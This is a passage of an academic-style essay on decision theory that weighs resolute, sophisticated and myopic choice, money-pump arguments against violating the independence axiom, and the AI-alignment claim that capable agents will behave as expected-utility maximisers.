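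Let g1, g2 and g3 be gambles and p a probability between 0 and 1. Let M1 give g1 with probability p and g3 with probability 1 − p, and let M2 be the same mixture with g2 in place of g1. In the decision tree, chance moves first, giving the agent g3 with probability 1 − p and a choice between g1 and g2 with probability p. An option is acceptable if no available alternative is better. To cover ties, McClennen states dynamic consistency in terms of acceptability. The options acceptable at a later choice must match those prescribed by the plans acceptable at the start.

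1. The plan to take g1 leads to M1, and the plan to take g2 leads to M2. By plan reduction, M1 ≽ M2 exactly when the plan to take g1 is acceptable at the start.
2. By dynamic consistency, that plan is acceptable at the start exactly when taking g1 is acceptable at the later point.
3. By separability, taking g1 is acceptable at the later point exactly when it would be acceptable in a tree that began there.
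4. In that shorter tree the agent simply chooses between g1 and g2. By plan reduction again, g1 is acceptable there exactly when g1 ≽ g2.

So M1 ≽ M2 exactly when g1 ≽ g2, which is independence. Anyone who makes the Allais choices must reject at least one of the three conditions, and each kind of chooser rejects a different one. The myopic chooser rejects dynamic consistency. The resolute chooser rejects separability, since she takes the million at a point where she would gamble if the tree began there.

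The sophisticated chooser gives up plan reduction. She could plan to take the million by binding herself in advance or by choosing it freely later. Both plans lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, apart from the fee, but she counts only the first as available. McClennen regards her as dynamically consistent because she carries out the plan she adopts. Etchart-Vincent disagrees because the chooser ranks another plan higher.

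There are also reasons to reject plan reduction that don't depend on predicting one's own lapses. In *Time, Hope, and Independence*, Faria (2016) defends a model by the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus in which the agent cares about when she learns the outcome. Someone who enjoys hoping may want the draw to come later, even if the prizes and probabilities stay the same. She then prefers one plan to another that leads to the same lottery, and she can do so without abandoning any plan.

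### McClennen's response, in 1983 and in 1990

"Sure-Thing Doubts" already contains an answer to the sequential argument. In Wakker's account, the argument is the third of the four defences of independence that McClennen examines, under the name "commutivity". Defenders of independence say that it makes no difference whether the agent chooses before or after the chance draw. After the draw she would pick the gamble she prefers, so before it she should pick the mixture that contains that gamble. McClennen sided with Allais, who had replied that the order does matter, because before the draw the agent can care about the whole spread of chances in front of her, and afterwards much of that spread is gone.

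This reply explains why the two choices might reasonably differ, but not what the agent should do when she faces both in one decision tree. Wakker's summary mentions no theory of how she should choose in that case. Gustafsson traces resolute choice to a 1985 paper by McClennen and to the 1990 book.

In the book, McClennen accepts the derivation but denies that it settles much. The chapter *Conclusions* (1990) grants that the three conditions entail independence "as a matter of logic". But someone who finds a violation of independence plausible can conclude instead that one of the conditions is false, and the proof doesn't show which one she should give up.

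McClennen rejects separability on pragmatic grounds. The sequential argument relies on the claim that people who violate independence do badly by their own standards. The resolute chooser violates independence but does not do badly. She carries out the plan she ranked highest, pays for no commitments and has no reason to refuse free information. In the tree with the $5,000 offer, the sophisticated agent loses money because she keeps separability. *Connections* (1990), an adjoining chapter, describes resolute choice only as "a pragmatically defensible solution" for agents whose way of evaluating gambles doesn't fit expected utility.

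Machina reached an equivalent position in 1989. On his interpretation, a risk the agent has already run is used up but still relevant to her choice. When the resolute agent arrives at the later point, she has already run the 89% chance of a million, so she still compares the whole gambles, 1 against 0.9901, and takes the million.

His best-known illustration is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it but prefers tossing a coin to handing it to one of them. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. If she treated the situation as new, she would want to toss again. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. That seems right about the mother, and it leaves the Allais case harder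 to defend, because nobody treats the agent unfairly if she gambles after the draw. A critic of separability has to say that the lost 89% chance matters even when it makes no difference to what the agent would get.

### Is it rational to be resolute?

Gustafsson argues in "Against Resolute Choice", a section of his book, that the idea loses its appeal once its workings are spelled out. He finds six versions in the literature. In the plainest, the agent takes the million while preferring the gamble. He objects that her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended such choices by arguing that the agent still does better than if she had never adopted the plan. In the example, she gets $1 million instead of the $995,000 she would have had by paying for the commitment. Gustafsson replies, as Michael Bratman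 had, that this comparison is no longer relevant when she acts. By then she can't buy the commitment, and keeping to the plan means giving up a gamble she prefers.

Gustafsson also finds a version in McClennen's 1985 and 1990 writings in which adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that she wants the million when she arrives. He objects that if she must change her preferences to stay out of trouble, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones. He adds that a power to change them is a further option, which belongs in the decision tree and might carry a cost. If changing them cost the agent in the example more than $9,900, she would do better to keep her original preferences and end up with Gamble 2.

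The objection about cost is sound, but it limits resolute choice rather than refuting it, because an agent who can keep to a plan at no cost still doesn't need to pay. The objection that the resolute agent gives up her original preferences is less convincing. She still prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and she would still gamble if offered the later choice on its own. Her ranking differs only at one point in one decision tree. To count this as giving up her original preferences, Gustafsson has to assume that they already fixed how she should rank the options at that point, which comes close to assuming separability.

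On another version, the agent cannot depart from a plan once she has adopted it. This is implausible, since people do break their plans. The power to bind herself in this way would again be an extra option, like the commitment on sale for $5,000.

In his later writings, McClennen appeals instead to a preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson finds one form of it in McClennen's 1997 work, where it is a preference about the agent's other preferences, and another in his 2009 work, where the agent cares directly about how she arrived at an outcome. He argues that the 1997 form collapses into the 2009 one, because anything that motivates her is part of her overall preferences. He then asks why she should care about following a plan once her reasons for it no longer hold. The 2009 form also creates a problem for McClennen's original case. If "a million, having kept to the plan" is a different outcome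 from "a million", the tree no longer contains the Allais gambles, and the dispute is once again about how finely to describe outcomes.

In the remaining version, the agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help here, because she does prefer to depart.

McClennen devoted a chapter of the book to the feasibility of resolute choice. In a passage that Jaffray quotes, he describes it as "a cooperative arrangement" between the agent's present self and her later ones. In the tree with the $5,000 offer, both selves do better if they cooperate. Otherwise, the earlier self buys the commitment and the later one gets $995,000. But when no commitment is for sale, the earlier self can't stop the later one from gambling. The later self values the gamble at about 1.65 and keeping to the plan at 1. She gains nothing from the arrangement, so mutual benefit can't explain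 why she should honour it.

Jaffray sees the same difficulty. He notes that game theory recommends sophisticated choice to selves who don't cooperate, and asks why they should cooperate. He answers that successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. This makes cooperation more plausible, but it doesn't show that a self who would lose by cooperating has a reason to do so.

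### Working out a resolute plan

Resolute choice also makes planning harder. An expected-utility maximiser can solve a decision tree backwards. She settles the last choices first, replaces each with the value of its best option, and repeats until she reaches the start. This method, dynamic programming, works because the best continuation from any point doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Jaffray points out that someone who gives up separability loses this guarantee. She has to compare complete plans, and there may be far too many. In a tree with 20 choices between two options, working backwards takes 20 comparisons, while the number of complete plans can exceed a million.

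Jaffray looked for forms of cooperation between an agent's successive selves that the agent could compute. In the weakest form, each self need only take steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. A plan is undominated if no other available plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This rule keeps the agent from paying to return to a position she has already been in, and from paying to avoid information. It doesn't guarantee a good plan overall, because she can take one step from one undominated plan and the next from another, and Jaffray gives an example in which the combination is dominated.

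In his stronger procedure, the agent first assigns various sets of probabilities to the states and finds, for each set, the plan with the highest expected gain. Ordinary backward calculation can find these plans, all of which are undominated. She then works back through the part of the tree that the plans cover. At each point she chooses by her own criterion, but only among continuations that belong to one of the plans. She always ends up with an undominated plan, though it may not be the one she would have ranked highest at the start.

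## Replies to McClennen and the claim that coherent agents maximise expected utility

McClennen's critics replied that an agent who keeps a complete ranking of her options while violating independence will choose incoherently over time. The same reasoning supports the claim that a sufficiently capable AI agent will behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

### The 1988 exchange

In 1988 the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published a dispute about which axiom to give up, if any. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld would give up ordering, which requires the agent to be able to rank any two options. McClennen would give up independence, and the economist Peter Hammond would keep both.

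Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, lists "Sure-Thing Doubts" among the works that accommodate the Allais choices by relaxing independence. He defends an alternative from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which an agent may be undecided between several probability and utility functions. An option passes Levi's main test if it has the highest expected utility on at least one pair of these functions.

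Seidenfeld's target is an agent who ranks everything, violates independence and chooses in the sophisticated way. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, illustrates the argument with a small decision tree. With the prizes changed to suit the risk-weighting agent, it offers her two moves before the draw:

- Pay nothing. She gets $1 million on tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11 she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.
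- Pay $5,000. She gets $995,000 on tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11 she chooses between $995,000 and nothing.

The argument then runs:

1. If she doesn't pay, she will gamble on tickets 1 to 11, which makes that move worth 0.9901. Paying gives her $995,000 on every ticket, worth 0.995, so she pays.
2. Now replace the $995,000 on offer at the later choice with a 70.5% chance of $5 million. At that point she values both at 0.995, so she is indifferent between them.
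3. After the replacement, paying gives her an 89% chance of $995,000, a 7.8% chance of $5 million and a 3.2% chance of nothing. Before the draw this is worth about 0.938, so she no longer pays.
4. A coherent agent's plan stays acceptable when an option she would choose later gives way to one she finds equally good. Seidenfeld calls this dynamic substitution.
5. Her plan did not stay acceptable, so she is incoherent.

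Seidenfeld blames the agent's violation of independence, not her foresight. Levi's agent can also be foresighted, yet she avoids this trouble on the main test. If two options have the same expected utility on every function she takes seriously, swapping one for the other within a plan doesn't change the plan's expected utility on any of those functions.

McClennen denies step 4. Independence implies that a gamble stays equally good when one of its prizes is replaced by an equally good one. Someone who violates independence rejects that rule when chance determines which prize she gets, and McClennen sees no reason why she should accept it when her own choice determines this. This seems right as an objection to step 4 taken as a bare premise. A resolute agent can also reply that she would not be indifferent at the later choice, because she would still be comparing the whole gambles, worth 0.995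 and 0.938.

Seidenfeld answered with a proof of dynamic substitution. It assumes that the agent's tastes stay the same, that she chooses among plans by one fixed ranking, and that she counts a plan as available only if backward reasoning supports its later steps. In the proof, two plans differ only at one later choice, between equally good options, and a third plan is worse than both. The agent could take either option then, so Seidenfeld infers that both plans are acceptable at the start, and hence equally good.

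Rabinowicz replies that the inference fails. Suppose the agent gets $1 million if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn. If one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, she chooses between $1 million and a 70.7% chance of $5 million, and at that point she finds the two equally good. Before the draw, the plan to take the million is worth 1 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.943. If she keeps to a plan unless she finds another option better, she can carry out either plan, but only the first is acceptable. If she can't predict how she will break the tie, she can't count on carrying out either.

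The inference works if a plan counts as available whenever she *might* complete it. If she breaks the tie at random, both plans then have the same value, about 0.970. But that value depends on what else is on offer. The plan to take the million is worth 1 if the gamble is removed, and the plan to gamble is worth 0.943 if the million is removed instead. So she lacks the fixed ranking of plans that the rest of Seidenfeld's proof requires.

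Katie Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), thinks that the crux is how to model these ties and that Seidenfeld's argument is much more persuasive than his critics have allowed. Seidenfeld objected that Rabinowicz had overlooked the assumption of stable preferences, and Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), answered by clarifying what stability means. The outcome matters a good deal to defenders of sophisticated choice but less to McClennen, since a resolute agent can break a tie by consulting her plan.

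Hammond derived both axioms from what he called consequentialism, the requirement that behaviour in a decision tree depend only on the outcomes available. He applied it to every part of a tree as well as to the whole, so his argument assumes separability, the premise McClennen rejects. Steele criticises Hammond's argument too, but offers a related one, based on sure losses, that she thinks serves his aims better.

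### Gustafsson's money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades through which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free. The tree with the $5,000 commitment is close to one. If the agent already owns the guaranteed million and is later offered the gamble in exchange for it, the sophisticated chooser pays to cancel an offer she could have refused for free.

Gustafsson has a second pump that relies only on the two Allais preferences, whatever the agent would prefer once one of tickets 1 to 11 had come up. A coin toss decides which gamble she holds:

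| Coin | She starts with | Trade offered after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4, for $2,000 |
| Tails | Gamble 2 | Gamble 1, for $2,000 |

She would accept either trade. Yet before the toss, her starting position and the position after the trades offer the same chances: 5% of $5 million, 50% of $1 million and 45% of nothing. The trades would therefore cost her $2,000 without improving her chances. If someone offers to call them off for $1,000, she pays, and ends up $1,000 poorer in every state than if she had refused every trade.

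The pump assumes that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after some small charge, and that she prefers any gamble to one that replaces each of its outcomes with an equally likely but worse one. Risk-weighting agents accept both assumptions. The pump also needs the norm that a rational agent who knows the whole tree doesn't pay for what she could keep for free, and the principle that rational preferences never force anyone to break such a norm. Finally, the agent must reason backwards and treat each part of the tree as if it stood alone. McClennen's resolute agent doesn't treat the parts this way. She keeps Gamble 2 after tails and Gamble 3 after heads, and pays nothing.

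How much of expected utility the pumps would establish depends on which version of independence they support. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, shows that a weak version follows from few assumptions. It forbids an agent who prefers g1 to g2 from preferring the g2 mixture to the g1 mixture. But it lets her be indifferent between the mixtures, so some rivals to expected utility are compatible with it.

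In his example, which he calls implausible, a gamble's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a "cancelling" one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is then better than a neutral one, but if each is mixed with an even chance of the cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. Gustafsson adds transitivity and a stronger dominance principle to exclude such ties. He adds completeness to exclude cases where the agent neither prefers one mixture nor is indifferent between them. In the 2020 paper he doubted that arguments of this kind could establish completeness, but his book offers a money-pump argument for it.

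### Free information and dominated strategies

Wakker's result that every violator of independence would sometimes refuse free information drew three published comments. In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, Sobel (1989) pointed out that the result proves only that each violator would refuse it in some case. Wakker's case uses one chance event to settle both gambles. If separate dice settle them, the agent may well want to see the dice, because she could then pick whichever gamble had come out well. Wakker agreed that he had claimed only that cases of refusal exist.

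Another commentator, the economist David Kelsey, asked whether refusing information is always irrational. Someone who may carry a gene that kills at about 40 might decline a test, even if the result would change none of her plans, to avoid living with the knowledge that she will die young. Wakker replied that if the result affected neither her actions nor her utilities, she should be indifferent to the test, and he suspected that in Kelsey's story the utilities change. Wakker had already conceded in 1988 that replies like this can look circular. Still, the gene case is a poor defence of the Allais agent, who avoids learning which tickets remain because of what she would do with the information, not because she has anything to fear from the news itself.

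The philosopher Rachael Briggs turned this into an objection to Buchak's theory. Suppose someone offers the agent $1,000 to learn whether one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up before she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2. As in Wakker's case, learning would lead her to choose Gamble 2. That is worth only about 0.991 to her even with the extra $1,000, so she declines the offer and takes Gamble 1. But she could have accepted the money, learned the result and still chosen Gamble 1, which would have given her $1,001,000 on every ticket.

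Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that choosing a strategy is irrational if an available one dominates it. But she denies that the dominating strategy is available to a sophisticated chooser. On the view of agency that makes sophisticated choice natural, a person is a series of selves, each deciding only for its own moment. The earlier self can't take the million on the later self's behalf, any more than she could for a stranger. Briggs answers, in a passage Buchak quotes, that a strategy can count as available even if the agent never gets to choose all of it at once.

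Buchak compares the case to a game in which two players reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached. On the standard view neither player is irrational, since each did the best she could given what the other would do. The comparison is fair, but the same defence applies to circular preferences. An agent with such preferences who foresees her own trades and pays to avoid them is also a series of selves, each doing its best. If nobody is to blame for her loss, the money pump argument against circular preferences fails too, and few defenders of risk-weighting want to give up transitivity.

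Buchak's other defence is resolute choice, which she suggests may be best for anyone who thinks a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack. Briggs doesn't dispute that resolute choosers avoid dominated strategies. Buchak and Briggs also agree that a theorist who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks choosing dominated strategies over time is irrational must reject the risk-weighted theory.

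Briggs's remaining complaint is that risk-weighting makes deciding more work. For a risk-weighting agent, the value of part of an act depends on the rest of it, so she can't divide a problem into pieces and value each separately. Irving LaValle, the third commentator on Wakker, had drawn the drastic conclusion that without independence a decision tree should contain "all preference-relevant aspects of the future of the universe".

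Not every departure from P2 makes planning this hard. In *Decomposable Choice Under Uncertainty*, Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak (2000) study a weaker condition. It requires that if an agent can't improve on act f by switching to g only if E occurs, or by switching only if E doesn't occur, then she can't improve on f by switching in both cases. A plan is then best from the outset if she can't improve it by changing any one branch with the rest held fixed.

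The risk-weighting agent fails this condition. She values a sure $240,000 at 0.24 and an even chance of $1 million at 0.25. Suppose a coin is tossed before she gets either, and she plans to take the $240,000 however it lands. Switching to the gamble after only one of the two outcomes, heads or tails, lowers the plan's value to 0.1825. Switching after both raises it to 0.25, so she would never find the better plan if she checked one branch at a time.

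For known probabilities, the condition is equivalent to betweenness, which ranks any mixture of two gambles between them. To see that betweenness implies the condition, suppose f is at least as good as each single switch. Then, by betweenness, f is at least as good as an even mixture of the two switched acts. That mixture has the same chances as an even mixture of f and g. If g were better than f, the mixture would be better than f too, so f must be at least as good as g. Some theories that satisfy betweenness allow the Allais choices, so an agent can make them and still check her plans branch by branch. But she can't ignore the other branches when she checks one, because what she would have received there still affects which option is better.

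### The claim about AI agents

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have used coherence arguments to predict how advanced systems will behave. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system able to improve itself would come to act on a consistent utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) developed the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The defenders don't need an explicit utility function inside the machine. They claim that the better an agent becomes at not defeating its own purposes, the more its choices will look like expected-utility maximisation. The argument has four steps:

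1. A sufficiently capable agent avoids dominated strategies, since training, competition or its own redesign will remove them.
2. An agent that violates an axiom of expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent satisfies the axioms.
4. Any agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

Yudkowsky had defended step 2 for independence in a 2008 essay, *The Allais Paradox*. In his example, a hundred-sided die gives an agent a 34% chance of staying in a game. If the agent stays in, a switch decides whether it gets $24,000 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Before the roll, the agent prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000, so it pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If it stays in, it then prefers the certain $24,000 and pays another penny to set the switch back, which leaves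 it two cents poorer with the switch in its original position.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to step 2 on different grounds. He argues that the theorems defenders cite establish step 4 but don't show that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between either of them and B. It might therefore trade A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off for certain. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse A− and keep B.

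Like resolute choice, this policy lets past choices affect present ones, so both conflict with separability. But it is less demanding, because Thornley's agent has no preference between B and A− and gives up nothing it wants by keeping B, whereas McClennen's agent must refuse a gamble that it would prefer if the choice stood alone. In this respect Thornley is closer to Levi and Seidenfeld, who also thought ordering was the easier axiom to give up.

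The two objections also defend different kinds of agent. If Thornley is right, Gustafsson loses the premise he uses to rule out incomplete preferences, and therefore his argument for the full independence axiom. His money pump against the Allais choices doesn't assume completeness, so it would be unaffected. McClennen's objection answers that pump, but it doesn't defend incomplete preferences, since his agent can rank everything.

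*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is closer to McClennen's view. It describes completeness, transitivity and continuity as relatively uncontroversial and calls independence "the fifth postulate of decision theory", after Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Geometers spent centuries trying to prove that postulate from the others, then found consistent geometries without it. The post argues that an agent can similarly drop independence and still rank its options and choose consistently.

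The comparison with curved space holds as far as logic goes, and the risk-weighting agent is an example. But Yudkowsky's agent loses two cents, and studying curved space has no such consequence. To answer Yudkowsky, a critic of independence has to explain how the agent will choose once the die has landed. The post also treats completeness as safer than it is, given Thornley's objection.

McClennen's doubts affect step 2, but only for independence. They don't affect step 4, which is a theorem, and he could accept step 1. He denies that an agent that violates independence must at some point pursue a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky's agent pays twice because it treats the choice after the roll as a new one. A resolute agent pays one penny to set the switch to the gamble and leaves it there. Step 2 therefore needs the extra premise that a capable agent will choose at each point as if the decision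 tree began there.

Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice, that acting against one's present preference is irrational, doesn't supply this premise. The AI argument is a prediction about which agents will remain once wasteful behaviour has gone, and a resolute agent wastes nothing in these trees, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. A designer, or an agent able to rewrite itself, might also find it easier than a human does to ensure that a plan is carried out. A defender of step 2 could still argue that the methods which produce capable agents favour a fresh calculation at every choice, perhaps because comparing complete plans takes so much computation. But that argument would depend on how agents are built and how much computation planning takes, which the theorems about expected utility don't address.
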